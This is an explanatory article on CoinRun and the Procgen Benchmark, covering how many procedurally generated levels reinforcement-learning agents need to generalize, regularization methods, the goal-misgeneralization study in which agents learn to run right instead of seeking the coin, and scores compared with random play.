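# CoinRun and Procgen experiments on training levels, generalization and learned goals

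## The games, the agents and two ways to fail on new levels

CoinRun is a small platform game that OpenAI released in 2018 for research on reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. A generator builds its levels at random, so researchers can choose how many levels a program trains on and then test it on levels it was not trained on. In December 2019 OpenAI released *Procgen Benchmark*, a collection of sixteen such games that includes CoinRun.

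Researchers have used the games to study two questions. The first is how many levels a program must train on before it can handle new ones. The second is whether a program that can handle new levels heads for the thing that earned reward in training, or for something else that happened to coincide with it.

### Learning to play from pixels

The agent is the program that plays the game. At each step it receives an image of the screen and chooses an action, and the game returns a number called the reward. An episode is one attempt at a level. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action based on what it sees. The aim of training is a policy that collects as much reward as possible, as OpenAI's introductory *Part 1: Key Concepts in RL* explains. The agent learns only from the pixels and the reward, without being told what a coin or an enemy looks like.

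In these experiments the policy is a neural network. It takes a 64 × 64 pixel image with three colour channels (12,288 numbers) and outputs a probability for each possible action. The program then draws the next action at random according to those probabilities. The network usually has no memory, so each action depends only on the current image.

The same network also outputs a single number, its prediction of how much reward is still to come. Researchers call the part that chooses actions the actor and the part that predicts future reward the critic. The critic influences the actor only during training, so a trained agent can move towards places where the critic predicts little future reward.

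The critic's prediction discounts later rewards, usually by a factor of 0.999 per step. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2019), which introduced CoinRun, gives a range of 50 to 500 steps for an optimal agent to complete a level. With this discount, a coin 50 steps away counts for about 95% of its full value and one 500 steps away for about 61%, so a direct route is worth more than a detour.

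Most of the agents learned through proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017). PPO alternates between playing with the current policy and updating it. After each period of play, the algorithm compares what followed each action with what the critic had predicted. The update makes actions that turned out better than predicted more likely in similar pictures, and those that turned out worse less likely.

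A single batch of play is thin evidence, so PPO also discourages large changes. For each action the update tries to maximize

min(r · A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A)

where A is the advantage (how much better the action turned out than predicted), r is the action's new probability divided by its old one, and "clip" holds r within the stated range. With the common setting ε = 0.2, suppose the policy jumped with probability 0.10 in some picture and the jump went well. Raising that probability to 0.12 improves the objective; raising it further gains nothing until the policy has played again and produced fresh evidence. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2020), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, the Procgen paper, set the length of each round of play at 65,536 steps, spread over 256 copies of the game. Their standard training run of 200 million steps thus amounts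 to about 3,000 rounds.

### The rules of CoinRun

In CoinRun, the player's character starts at the far left of a level and has to cross a series of platforms to reach a single coin at the far right. Buzzsaws, enemies that pace back and forth, and lava at the bottom of chasms kill the character on contact. Boxes are harmless, and the character can walk past them or land on top. The player can run left or right, jump, jump diagonally, step down from a box, or do nothing (Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020, *Understanding RL Vision*). The left and right controls still work in mid-air, but with less effect. The episode ends when the character touches the coin, when it dies, or after 1,000 steps.

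The agent earns a fixed reward, 10 points in the Procgen version, only for reaching the coin. It gets nothing for moving right, clearing a saw or staying alive, and dying carries no penalty beyond losing the chance to reach the coin. The intended goal, meaning what the agent is rewarded for in training, is therefore to reach the coin.

The view stays centred on the character and scrolls as it moves. In a long level, the agent can't see the coin at the far end until it has covered most of the distance.

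The Procgen version of CoinRun differs slightly from the 2018 original. In the original, the shades of two small squares in the top left corner of every picture show the character's horizontal and vertical velocity. Without them, an agent can't tell from a single picture whether the character is rising or falling. The Procgen version omits the squares by default, and Cobbe and colleagues write in the Procgen paper that this makes the game significantly harder. The Procgen version also uses a set of 15 button combinations shared by all sixteen Procgen games, and some of these combinations do nothing in a given game.

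The two versions also set difficulty differently. The original generator picks a difficulty from 1 to 3 for each level, which affects the number of sections, their length and height, and how often obstacles appear. Procgen has an "easy" and a "hard" setting for the whole population of levels, and levels still vary a lot within each setting. Scores from the two versions are therefore not directly comparable.

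### Levels from seeds

In procedural generation, an algorithm rather than a human designer lays out a game's content. The CoinRun generator starts from a number called the seed, which determines every random choice: the number and type of platform sections, the position of crates, the type and position of obstacles, and the background. A seed always produces the same level, and two different seeds almost never produce the same one. The 2018 game has 2³² seeds, more than four billion. In all these experiments, a level is one generated instance of a game. Under CoinRun's default rules, the coin is always at the same end of the level.

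Seeds solve a problem with earlier benchmarks, where researchers commonly trained agents on a fixed set of games, such as old Atari titles, and then measured performance on the same games. OpenAI's announcement of CoinRun, *Quantifying generalization in reinforcement learning*, likened this to testing on the training set, a basic mistake in other branches of machine learning. An agent that scores well on a familiar level may have learned to jump over saws, or it may have stored a sequence of moves that happens to work there. Once the seed is fixed, the same moves always produce the same result in a Procgen game, so a stored sequence can succeed every time.

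With a generator, the researcher can tell these explanations apart by training on some seeds and testing on others. OpenAI's documentation for the Procgen software, *Procedurally Generated Game-Like RL Environments*, describes two settings for this, the lowest seed and the number of levels. A lowest seed of 0 and a count of 500 restrict training to 500 particular levels. The researcher then tests the agent on levels drawn from the full range of seeds, which are very unlikely to repeat a training level. The agent does not learn during the test.

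The generalization gap is the average score on the training levels minus the average score on unseen levels from the same generator. If an agent collects the coin in 95% of its training levels and in 70% of unseen levels, the gap is 25 percentage points. A large gap is a sign of overfitting, meaning that the policy depends on details of the levels it trained on. A small gap doesn't always mean that the agent performs well. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a model performing at chance in both training and testing has a gap of zero, and recommend reading the gap alongside the test score.

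### New levels and a new generator

The gap measures performance on levels that are new but of a familiar kind. In an unseen CoinRun level, the saws and platforms are in new places, but the coin is still at the far right, as in every training level. A harder test changes how the levels are generated. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) altered CoinRun so that the coin could appear anywhere accessible in the level, and left the character, hazards and reward unchanged.

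An agent can pass one of the two tests and fail the other. For example, one imaginary agent heads for the coin, a second runs to the right-hand end and ignores the coin, and a third dies at the first saw. In this example, the coin in the altered level sits on a ledge away from the route to the end.

| Agent | Unseen level, coin at the far right | Altered level, coin on a ledge |
|---|---|---|
| Heads for the coin | Gets the coin: 10 points | Gets the coin: 10 points |
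| Runs to the right-hand end | Gets the coin: 10 points | Reaches the end without it: 0 points |
| Dies at the first saw | 0 points | 0 points |

On ordinary unseen levels, the agent that seeks the coin and the agent that runs right can't be told apart, however many levels are tested. The altered level separates them, but the agent that runs right and the agent that dies both score zero there. To find out what went wrong, a researcher has to record where the character ended up as well as the score.

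The agent that dies shows a capability failure, in which an agent dies or gets stuck because it is incompetent in a new situation. The right-runner shows what Langosco and colleagues call goal misgeneralization, which they also define formally in terms of probabilities. This agent still times its jumps and avoids the enemies on the altered level, but it uses those skills to get to the wrong place. Langosco and colleagues regard goal misgeneralization as potentially more dangerous than capability failure, because incompetence leads only to accidents, whereas an agent that capably pursues the wrong goal can bring about arbitrarily bad outcomes.

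"Goal" here describes behaviour. An agent has the goal of going right if, across many levels, it acts like a player trying to go right, whether or not anything inside its network represents a destination.

Goal misgeneralization can occur even when the reward is specified correctly. CoinRun rewards the agent only for reaching the coin, as its designers intended, and an agent that has learned to run right scores badly on that reward when the coin is moved. In reward misspecification, by contrast, the designers reward the wrong thing, and the agent scores highly by doing something they did not want.

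Going right is an example of a proxy goal, which is a goal other than the intended one that earns nearly the same reward in training. The same training levels can allow several proxy goals. When the coin is always beside the wall at the right-hand end, "go right", "go to the wall" and "go to the coin" lead to much the same moves, and the reward alone doesn't favor any of them. The goal the agent learns then depends on what the network and the training algorithm pick up most easily.

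A distinguishing level is one in which pursuing the proxy goal earns less reward than pursuing the intended one, so it can correct the proxy goal. The ledge level is a distinguishing level for "go right". Moving the coin does not always produce such a level. If the coin is halfway along the only corridor, an agent that runs right still hits it and collects the full reward. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) defines the idea formally and illustrates it with a mouse in a maze. If the cheese is in the top left corner, "go to the corner" and "go to the cheese" lead to the same square, but if the cheese is elsewhere, a mouse that goes to the corner does not get it.

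In a level that is not distinguishing, an agent that runs right and an agent that seeks the coin both receive 10 points, so PPO does not penalize the proxy goal. Experimenters can therefore choose the number of training levels and the share of distinguishing levels separately. A generator that always puts the coin at the far right can produce 100,000 different arrangements of platforms, saws and enemies, none of them distinguishing.

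## CoinRun in 2018: how many levels an agent needs

The first CoinRun experiment varied the number of training levels and kept the coin at the far right. Cobbe and colleagues wanted to know how many levels an agent must practise on before it does as well on new levels as on familiar ones. Agents needed thousands of levels, and the number depended on both the network and the game.

### The experiment

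Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on nine sets of levels. Eight were fixed sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, and each episode used a level picked at random from the set. The ninth set was unbounded, with a new random seed for each episode, so the agent almost never played the same level twice.

Every agent trained with PPO for 256 million steps, however many levels were in its training set, so agents with more levels got less practice on each one. In OpenAI's announcement, Cobbe and colleagues reported that an episode lasted 100 steps on average, which means a training run had about 2.5 million episodes. At that average, an agent with 100 levels would play each one about 25,000 times, and an agent with 16,000 levels would play each one about 160 times.

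After training, the researchers averaged each agent's results over 10,000 episodes, on training levels and on unseen levels. They ran the experiment five times, each time with newly generated training sets, so that the result would not depend on one lucky choice of levels.

The researchers also compared two convolutional networks. Such networks scan the picture with small filters, so a filter that responds to a saw does so anywhere on the screen. The smaller network, Nature-CNN, has three convolutional layers and follows a 2015 design for Atari games. The larger, IMPALA-CNN, comes from the 2018 IMPALA system. It is deeper and uses residual blocks, groups of layers that add their output to their input, which makes deep networks easier to train.

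The table gives the percentage of levels in which the agent reached the coin, averaged over the five runs. The gaps are in percentage points and were calculated before rounding.

| Training levels | Nature-CNN, training | Nature-CNN, unseen | Gap | IMPALA-CNN, training | IMPALA-CNN, unseen | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 32.7 | 99.4 | 66.6 | 32.8 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 27.3 | 99.2 | 80.3 | 18.9 |
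| 1,000 | 95.7 | 72.5 | 23.2 | 97.7 | 84.8 | 12.9 |
| 2,000 | 92.7 | 75.6 | 17.1 | 97.8 | 90.9 | 6.9 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 11.8 | 97.7 | 95.9 | 1.8 |
| 8,000 | 88.9 | 84.0 | 4.9 | 98.1 | 97.3 | 0.8 |
| 12,000 | 89.1 | 86.4 | 2.7 | 98.1 | 97.5 | 0.6 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 1.7 | 98.0 | 97.8 | 0.3 |
| Unbounded | 90.9 | 90.0 | 0.8 | 98.1 | 98.3 | −0.2 |

When trained on 100 levels, both networks solved almost all of those levels but failed on a third of new ones. The gap between success rates on training and new levels fell below two percentage points at 4,000 training levels for the larger network and 16,000 for the smaller one.

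The larger network did better on unseen levels only when it had enough training levels. The two networks were equal with 100 training levels, but with 4,000 the larger one was more than 17 points ahead. Cobbe and colleagues also tried an even larger network, with five residual blocks instead of three and twice as many channels in each layer. It did better still, but they saw diminishing returns beyond that size.

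As the number of training levels rose from 100 to 8,000, the smaller network's gap between training and test scores shrank by about 28 points, but more than 10 of those points came from a lower score on the training levels. The network could no longer fit every level it trained on, and even with unlimited levels it missed the coin about one time in ten.

Cobbe and colleagues describe a test set made up only of high-difficulty levels, whereas the training sets mixed all three difficulties. This difference could have exaggerated the gaps between training and test scores. It seems to have mattered little, though, because the training and test scores of agents with unlimited training levels were within a point of each other (bottom row of the table).

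### Why few levels permit memorizing

These networks can learn to take a particular action when they see a particular image, though without a memory they can't replay a stored list of moves. Suppose that only one of 100 training levels has a desert background and two crates near the start, and that a long jump at the second crate clears an enemy not yet in view. The jump works every time, so PPO makes it more likely whenever that image appears, and the network doesn't have to learn anything about enemies.

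Now suppose the agent trains on 10,000 levels, and hundreds of them have a desert background and two crates. In some of these, a long jump clears an enemy, and in others it ends in lava. The updates from these levels conflict, so the background and crates no longer help the agent decide whether to jump. Jumping when a saw is close works in nearly all the levels, so those updates reinforce each other. The agent also gets fewer attempts at each level to learn its peculiarities from, and the network has more of them to store. With unlimited levels, remembering one doesn't help because the agent won't see it again.

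In *Instance-based Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Bertran, Phielipp and colleagues (2020) proved that a policy suited to new levels can do worse on the training levels than one that first identifies which level it is in. An agent can identify a level by its background or by its layout, for example if only one training level has two enemies before the first platform. Maximizing reward on a fixed set of levels therefore encourages memorization, and the researchers compare an agent that memorizes to a speedrunner, a player who knows a game by heart and races through it.

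They also tested this on CoinRun with 500 training levels, using a network with a memory. The basic agent averaged 9.74 points out of 10 on its training levels and 7.47 on new ones. An agent trained on unlimited levels averaged 9.14 on the same 500 levels and 9.05 on new ones. The agent with the more general policy therefore did worse on the 500 levels. When it reached the coin there, it took nearly five steps longer on average, in episodes that typically lasted 45 to 50 steps. This fits the speedrunning account, although the difference varied widely from level to level.

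The same argument has a mathematical form, which Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025), in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, state as a limit on the generalization gap:

gap ≤ √(2D² · I / N)

N is the number of training levels, and D is a constant at least twice the largest absolute value of any policy's expected total reward. I is the mutual information between the level and the actor's internal features, which are the numbers the network computes from the picture before choosing an action. It measures how much those features narrow down which level the agent is in. If they contain no information about the level, I is zero, and so is the formula's upper limit on the gap.

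At the other extreme, the features identify the level with certainty, and I equals the natural logarithm of N. If a coin counts as 1, D is 2, and the limit on the gap is about 61 percentage points with 100 levels, 32 with 500, 13 with 4,000 and 7 with 16,000. The limit shrinks as levels are added, even for an agent that recognizes every training level, because the logarithm grows much more slowly than N. All the measured gaps in the table lie below these limits. But the formula gives only a maximum, and it doesn't explain why the larger network's gap at 4,000 levels was so much smaller than the smaller network's.

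Garcin and colleagues also show that the information the features carry about the level, I, usually can't reach zero, even for an ideal player. In a level full of chasms, for example, the features would indicate a jump more often than usual, which is a clue to the level. Some of the extra information may come from the critic. When they gave the actor and critic separate networks in Procgen games, the actor's features carried 20% less information about the level than the shared features had, and the critic's carried 35% more.

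Before CoinRun, *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues, 2018) measured how much agents can memorize. The agents moved through small mazes, collecting objects with positive rewards and avoiding those with negative ones. The maximum score was 2.1. In the simplest mazes, convolutional agents reached that maximum on their training levels whether they had 10 levels or 10,000. On new mazes they averaged −0.1 after training on 10 levels, 1.2 after 100, 2.0 after 1,000 and 2.1 after 10,000.

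Zhang and colleagues then changed the training mazes so that agents could learn nothing general about the objects. In each maze, an object's usual reward had a 50% chance of switching sign, and the result stayed fixed for that maze. An agent could do well only by remembering each maze separately. Agents trained on 1,000 such mazes still averaged 2.0 in training, and those trained on 10,000 averaged 1.2. On ordinary test mazes, they scored below zero. Networks of this kind could memorize about a thousand arbitrary mazes almost perfectly, which makes it less surprising that CoinRun agents overfit to sets of a similar size.

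### Two harder games

Cobbe and colleagues repeated the experiment on two other games to check whether the need for thousands of levels was unique to CoinRun. Both games require the agent to explore, so the researchers added an LSTM, a network component that carries information from one step to the next. They ran each experiment three times, using the larger network.

CoinRun-Platforms scatters several coins at random across the platforms of a large level. Each coin is worth 1 point, and collecting them all earns another 9. The agent has to avoid moving monsters and sometimes retrace its steps. Because the game is much harder than CoinRun, training lasted 2 billion steps.

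| Training levels | Average score, training | Average score, unseen |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 14.0 | 2.2 |
| 400 | 12.2 | 5.7 |
| 1,600 | 10.4 | 8.9 |
| 6,400 | 11.7 | 11.4 |
| 25,600 | 12.2 | 12.2 |
| 102,400 | 13.8 | 13.8 |
| 409,600 | 15.2 | 15.2 |
| Unbounded | 16.0 | 15.9 |

The training score first fell as the number of training levels grew, as usually happens in machine learning because a larger training set is harder to fit. Beyond 1,600 levels it rose again, and with unlimited levels it was higher than with 100. Cobbe and colleagues attribute the rise to the range of difficulty among the levels. A large set acts as a kind of curriculum, in which skills learned on one level help with others, including other training levels.

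The gap between scores on training levels and unseen levels had almost closed at 6,400 training levels, but the score on unseen levels rose another 40% as more were added. More levels can therefore still help after the gap has closed. These agents also hadn't reached their limit, since with unlimited levels the average score settled at about 20 only after about 6 billion steps.

In RandomMazes, the agent searches for a goal in a maze between 3 and 25 cells wide and sees only the 9 × 9 patch of cells around it. The game has no enemies and very simple graphics, but agents needed more levels to generalize than in CoinRun. After training on 1,000 mazes, they reached the goal in 92.1% of familiar mazes and 68.1% of new ones. With 16,000 training mazes, the figures were 99.2% and 87.5%. In CoinRun, the same type of network without the LSTM had almost no gap between familiar and new levels at 16,000.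 In RandomMazes, the gap fell below one percentage point only at 64,000. As in CoinRun, agents scored higher on the training levels when the training set was large than when it was small.

The number of levels an agent needs therefore doesn't follow from how complicated a game looks. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that having to remember earlier events makes generalization harder, but leave open whether a different kind of memory would do better. They later extended the measurements to the sixteen Procgen games.

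### Narrowing the gap with 500 levels

If more levels are not available, a researcher can try to make memorizing harder. Methods for doing this are known as regularization and were already common in other branches of machine learning. Cobbe and colleagues tried several on a fixed set of 500 CoinRun levels, with the larger of their two main networks and three runs of each experiment:

- An L2 penalty discourages large weights, the adjustable numbers inside the network. It narrowed the gap noticeably, and a penalty of 0.0001 worked best.
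- Dropout switches off parts of the network at random during training. It helped less than the L2 penalty, even with twice as many training steps, and worked best when it switched off 10% of units.
- Data augmentation covered parts of each picture with rectangles of random size and colour, so the agent could not depend on any one detail. This improved scores on new levels.
- Batch normalization rescales the signals inside the network using averages over the current batch of pictures. It also gave a significant improvement.
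- Added randomness helped most. In one version the game sometimes replaced the agent's chosen action with a random one, and in another PPO paid the agent a larger bonus for keeping its choices varied. Each version helped about as much as the other.

Randomness may have been so effective in CoinRun because a memorized route works only if each move comes at the right moment, and a mistimed jump is often fatal. A random step can spoil the timing of a jump, and the agent then has to respond to what is on the screen. Zhang and colleagues had found much weaker effects in the maze study, where a wrong step usually delays the agent only a little. Their agents still memorized mazes with arbitrary rewards almost perfectly when the game repeated the previous action a quarter of the time or started the agent in a random place. Cobbe and colleagues expected the benefit to vary a great deal between games.

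In *An Empirical Study on Hyperparameters and their Interdependence for RL Generalization*, Song, Du and Jackson (2019) studied how randomness affects learning in CoinRun. They measured how closely the direction of the network updates from the training levels matched the direction of the updates that the test levels would have produced. Random actions made the two directions more similar, and greater similarity went with better scores on new levels. The effect depended heavily on the batch size, which is the amount of play that the algorithm averages for each update, so a method that works with one set of training settings may fail with another.

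Cobbe and colleagues found that combining an L2 penalty, data augmentation and batch normalization worked only slightly better than using any one of them alone, which suggests that all three address much the same problem. They had little success combining added randomness with the other methods, and did not know why.

Later work on the same 500 levels cast doubt on even the small gain from combining methods. In *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning with Selective Noise Injection and Information Bottleneck*, Igl, Ciosek and colleagues (2019) started with an L2 penalty and augmentation, and found that adding batch normalization or dropout lowered the score on new levels. Batch normalization did worst, although it was part of the best combination in the original study.

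Their explanation is that both methods add noise to the network, and in reinforcement learning the network also produces its own training data. If noise makes the agent jump into lava, the episode ends and the agent learns nothing about the rest of the level. Noise also makes the critic's predictions less reliable and disturbs the comparison between old and new action probabilities that PPO relies on. Igl and colleagues reduced the harm by turning the noise off during play and in the critic and keeping it only in part of the actor's updates. They got their best results by combining this with a penalty on how much information the network keeps about each picture.

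None of this made up for a shortage of levels. In the 500-level experiment by Bertran and colleagues, an L2 penalty and augmentation raised the average score on new levels from 7.47 to 7.99. Their method reached 8.23. It trained separate policies on different subsets of the levels and played with the average of them, so that no policy could exploit the levels it had trained on. Training on unlimited levels gave a score of 9.05.

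### A regularity shared by every level

Training on more levels discourages an agent from relying on a cue that works in only some of them, but not on one that works in all of them. Justesen, Khalifa and colleagues had already warned in *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation* (2018) that an agent trained on generated levels can overfit to the generator itself.

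Researchers trained agents on four small arcade games and tested them on both generated levels and levels designed by people. In a game based on *The Legend of Zelda*, an agent trained on a single human-made level scored 6.97 out of 8 on that level but did about as badly as random play on most others. Training on generated levels gave much better results on new generated levels. In Frogs, a version of *Frogger*, an agent whose levels became harder as it improved won 57% of the most difficult generated levels but none of the five designed by people.

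The Frogs agent always headed towards the goal, though it sometimes drowned on the way. Justesen and colleagues suspected that navigation was easy to learn because the goal is always at the top of the screen. They did not move the goal to test whether the agent was following it or just going up.

In the main CoinRun game, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so agents that ran right and agents that sought the coin would have earned the same scores, however many levels they trained on and with or without regularization. In CoinRun-Platforms the coins were scattered, so running right would not have collected them all, but Cobbe and colleagues tested those agents only on levels from the generator that made their training levels. Their experiments measured how well agents handled new arrangements of obstacles, but could not show which goal the agents had learned.

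## Procgen: sixteen games and what the generalization gap measures

The 2018 experiments covered only CoinRun and two related games, so it was unclear whether agents would need thousands of training levels in other games too. In the Procgen paper, Cobbe and colleagues repeated the measurement on sixteen games. Agents overfitted to small training sets in almost all of them, and in some games they needed as many as 10,000 training levels to do as well on unseen levels as on those they had trained on.

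### The games

The sixteen games set widely different tasks. The table describes eight of them.

| Game | What the player does | What changes between levels |
|---|---|---|
| Maze | A mouse finds a piece of cheese | The walls, and the size of the maze (3 × 3 to 25 × 25) |
| Heist | A thief collects coloured keys, opens the matching locks and takes a gem | The maze, the locks and the keys |
| Miner | A robot digs through dirt for diamonds, then leaves by an exit | The positions of boulders, diamonds and exit |
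| FruitBot | A robot passes through gaps in walls, collecting fruit and avoiding other objects | The walls, gaps, gates and objects |
| BigFish | A fish eats smaller fish until it is the biggest | When and where other fish appear |
| BossFight | A small starship destroys a large one | The large ship's health and attacks, and the meteors that give cover |
| Ninja | A ninja jumps between ledges to reach a mushroom | The ledges and bombs |
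| Climber | A character climbs platforms and collects stars | The platforms, stars and monsters |

The generators also differ in how much they vary the goal's location. In Ninja the mushroom is always at the end of the level, like the coin in CoinRun, but in Maze the cheese can be in many places.

### How many levels each game needs

For each game, Cobbe and colleagues generated training sets of 100, 300, 1,000, 3,000, 10,000, 30,000 and 100,000 levels at the hard setting. They trained agents on each set with PPO for 200 million steps, using IMPALA-CNN, the larger of the two main networks from the 2018 study. They repeated every run four times and tested the agents on the full range of levels.

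OpenAI wrote in its announcement that agents needed roughly 500 to 1,000 training levels in every game before they could generalize to new levels. Closing the generalization gap took up to 10,000 levels, depending on the game.

The published curves differ widely between games. The number of training levels made little difference in BossFight, where Cobbe and colleagues' plot shows average scores between about 8 and 12 points for agents trained on 100 to 100,000 levels, on both familiar and new levels. In FruitBot and BigFish, the averages span about 20 points. A likely reason is that every BossFight level involves much the same task, dodging one ship's fire and shooting back, while a FruitBot agent has to tell fruit from other objects, and with few training levels it may instead remember where the fruit is.

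Ninja and Climber are among the games that need the most training levels. Andres, Schäfer and colleagues (2023) replotted the Procgen curves for both games in *Using Offline Data to Speed Up Reinforcement Learning in Procedurally Generated Environments* and concluded that agents need more than 10,000 levels to minimize the generalization gap. In four tasks from MiniGrid, a collection of simple grid worlds, 1,000 levels were enough. Andres and colleagues attribute the difference to the greater variety of Procgen levels, although their MiniGrid agents also used a different training method.

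### Why training scores rise with more levels

In many of the games, scores on the training levels rose once the training set passed a certain size, as they had in CoinRun-Platforms. Cobbe and colleagues again attribute the rise to the mixture of easy and hard levels, which they call an implicit curriculum.

In Heist, the agent earns a reward only for reaching the gem. On a level with three locks, an agent that moves at random will almost never get the reward it needs to learn from. An agent that has learned from hundreds of easier levels to fetch a key and take it to the lock of the same colour can use that skill to reach the gem. An agent with a small training set can memorize the easy levels without learning a skill that helps it solve the hard ones.

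At the opposite extreme, Cobbe and colleagues picked one difficult level by hand in each of eight games, including CoinRun, Maze and Heist, and trained an agent on that level alone. After 200 million steps, the agents averaged zero in all eight games. Without easier levels to learn from, PPO could not learn even the level it was trained on. This supports the explanation only indirectly, because the researchers chose those levels for their difficulty. It does not show how much of the rise seen with ordinary training sets comes from easy levels helping with hard ones.

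### Training on a fixed sequence of levels

Atari games usually present the same levels in the same order. To imitate this, Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on a fixed sequence of Procgen levels at the easy setting. Agents began each episode on the first level, moved to the next when they completed one, and returned to the first when they failed. The researchers then tested the agents on randomly chosen levels.

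In most games the agents became competent at the first several levels of the sequence, and their training scores kept rising. They did so badly on random levels that Cobbe and colleagues concluded the agents had learned almost nothing general about the game. Since every episode started at the same point in the sequence, the agents got most of their practice on the earliest levels and could learn the right action for each familiar picture.

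Cobbe and colleagues write that agents rarely got past the twentieth level in any game. CoinRun may be an exception, since the scale of its plot runs to 1,200 points, or 120 coins at 10 points each. Either way, a training score that rises for 200 million steps is not evidence of a general skill if the levels always come in the same order.

### Larger networks

Cobbe and colleagues compared Nature-CNN, the standard IMPALA-CNN, and versions of IMPALA-CNN with two and four times as many channels in each layer. Doubling the channels roughly quadruples the number of weights, so the largest network had about sixteen times as many as the standard IMPALA-CNN. The researchers measured how fast each network learned with unlimited levels and how well it did on unseen levels after training on 500.

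Larger networks did better on both measures, though some games benefited more than others. Nature-CNN learned almost nothing, although it had reached the coin in about 90% of levels in the 2018 CoinRun experiment. A varied set of levels therefore helps only if the network is large enough to learn from it. In the 500-level experiment, the largest networks also did best on new levels, so a greater capacity to memorize need not worsen generalization.

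### The 200-level and 500-level protocols

One training run of 200 million steps took about 24 hours of work by a graphics processor. The full experiment, with sixteen games, seven training sets and four repetitions, comes to 448 runs and more than 10,000 processor-hours. Few researchers could repeat that for every new method, so Cobbe and colleagues recommended two cheaper tests:

- At the hard setting, train on 500 levels for 200 million steps.
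- At the easy setting, train on 200 levels for 25 million steps, which takes about three processor-hours.

In both cases the researcher tests the agent on the full range of levels. Cobbe and colleagues chose 500 training levels because agents begin to generalize at about that number, which leaves plenty of room for better methods to improve the results. The 200-level set remains common. *Imagined Autocurricula* (2025), for example, used recorded play from 200 levels per game to train a network that imitates the game, and then trained agents inside the imitation.

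Both tests use far fewer than 10,000 levels, so we would expect ordinary PPO to have a large gap. The tests are useful for comparing methods, but they don't measure how well an agent could do with more levels.

To average results over games with different scoring, researchers convert each score R to a normalized score:

(R − R_min) / (R_max − R_min)

R_max is the highest achievable score, or an estimate of it. R_min is the score of an agent trained without seeing the picture. For CoinRun, R_min is 5 and R_max is 10, so an agent that gets the coin in 80% of levels has a normalized score of 0.6. An agent that sees nothing still gets the coin about half the time, presumably by running right and jumping.

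### Better methods with the same number of levels

A competition in 2020 tested how far better methods could make up for a shortage of levels. Contestants' programs trained for 8 million steps on each of twenty games, four of which the organizers had kept secret. Mohanty, Kolobov and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks*, give the normalized scores on unseen levels:

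| Method | 200 training levels | Unlimited training levels |
|---|---|---|
| Winning team | 0.61 | 0.77 |
| Organizers' PPO | 0.20 | 0.37 |

With 200 levels, the winners scored higher than the organizers' PPO did with unlimited levels. They used data augmentation and a variant of PPO that partly separates the training of the actor and the critic. The second-place team, also with 200 levels, scored 0.53 using ordinary PPO with careful tuning and an L2 penalty, so part of the baseline's weakness came from its settings. But the winning team still scored 0.16 higher with unlimited levels than with 200.

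Generalization has been especially hard to improve in Maze and Heist. Many methods teach the agent to ignore details that vary between levels, such as colours and backgrounds. The layout of a maze also varies, but the agent can't ignore it because it determines the route. Zisselman, Lavie and colleagues (2023), in *Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL*, illustrated the problem by hiding the walls and the cheese. An agent with a memory could still solve 85% of its 128 training mazes. It could bump into walls until it recognized the maze, then follow the route it had learned. On new mazes it did about as well as random play.

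Zisselman and colleagues found that exploring generalizes much better than seeking reward. They trained agents to explore by giving them a bonus for each picture that differed from earlier ones in the episode. After training on 200 mazes, the performance gap between familiar and new mazes was 1.7% for these agents and 38.8% for agents trained to reach the cheese. Agents can easily memorize a particular route to the cheese, but exploring requires them to cover the whole maze.

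The researchers then combined the two kinds of agent. Several reward-seeking agents vote on each move, and if they disagree, the exploring agent takes over until they agree again. With 200 training levels, this method solved 83% of new Maze levels and 74% of new Heist levels. The best earlier method solved 66% of new Maze levels.

More recent gains have been modest. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained agents that estimate the future reward of each action and choose the action with the highest estimate. On the standard 200-level test, these agents had an average normalized score of 0.40 on unseen levels, compared with 0.33 for the published PPO results. Most of the improvement came in games with frequent rewards, such as BigFish and StarPilot, while Maze and Heist remained difficult.

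In *Leveraging weights signals*, Moulin and Elbers (2025) trained a second network to predict from an agent's weights how well the agent would generalize, and added the prediction to PPO's objective. This improved results on new CoinRun levels, but the second network had learned from CoinRun agents trained on only 20 levels for 150,000 steps, far below the usual scale. Andres and colleagues gave PPO agents recordings of successful play to imitate. In Ninja and Climber, they found that the diversity of the recordings mattered more than their quality.

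### Comparing agents with random play

A generalization gap is hard to interpret without knowing how well an agent could score by chance. Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, therefore measured a random floor, the score on the same levels of an agent that picks each of the 15 actions with equal probability.

Keshari trained PPO agents on 200 easy levels of eight games for 8 million steps and tested them on 100 levels they had not trained on. Each game had six runs, three with IMPALA-CNN and three with a variant that combines features at several scales. The table gives average scores for random play and for agents that sample their actions from the policy's probabilities, as they do in training. The gaps were calculated before rounding.

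| Game | Trained agent, training levels | Trained agent, unseen levels | Gap | Random play, unseen levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarPilot | 18.12 | 18.35 | −0.23 | 1.67 |
| FruitBot | 24.10 | 22.89 | 1.22 | −2.66 |
| BigFish | 4.40 | 2.82 | 1.58 | 0.84 |
| CoinRun | 5.74 | 5.72 | 0.02 | 3.28 |
| Miner | 7.48 | 5.93 | 1.55 | 1.17 |
| Dodgeball | 1.69 | 1.09 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| BossFight | 1.70 | 1.36 | 0.34 | 0.09 |
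| Heist | 4.42 | 2.88 | 1.54 | 3.15 |

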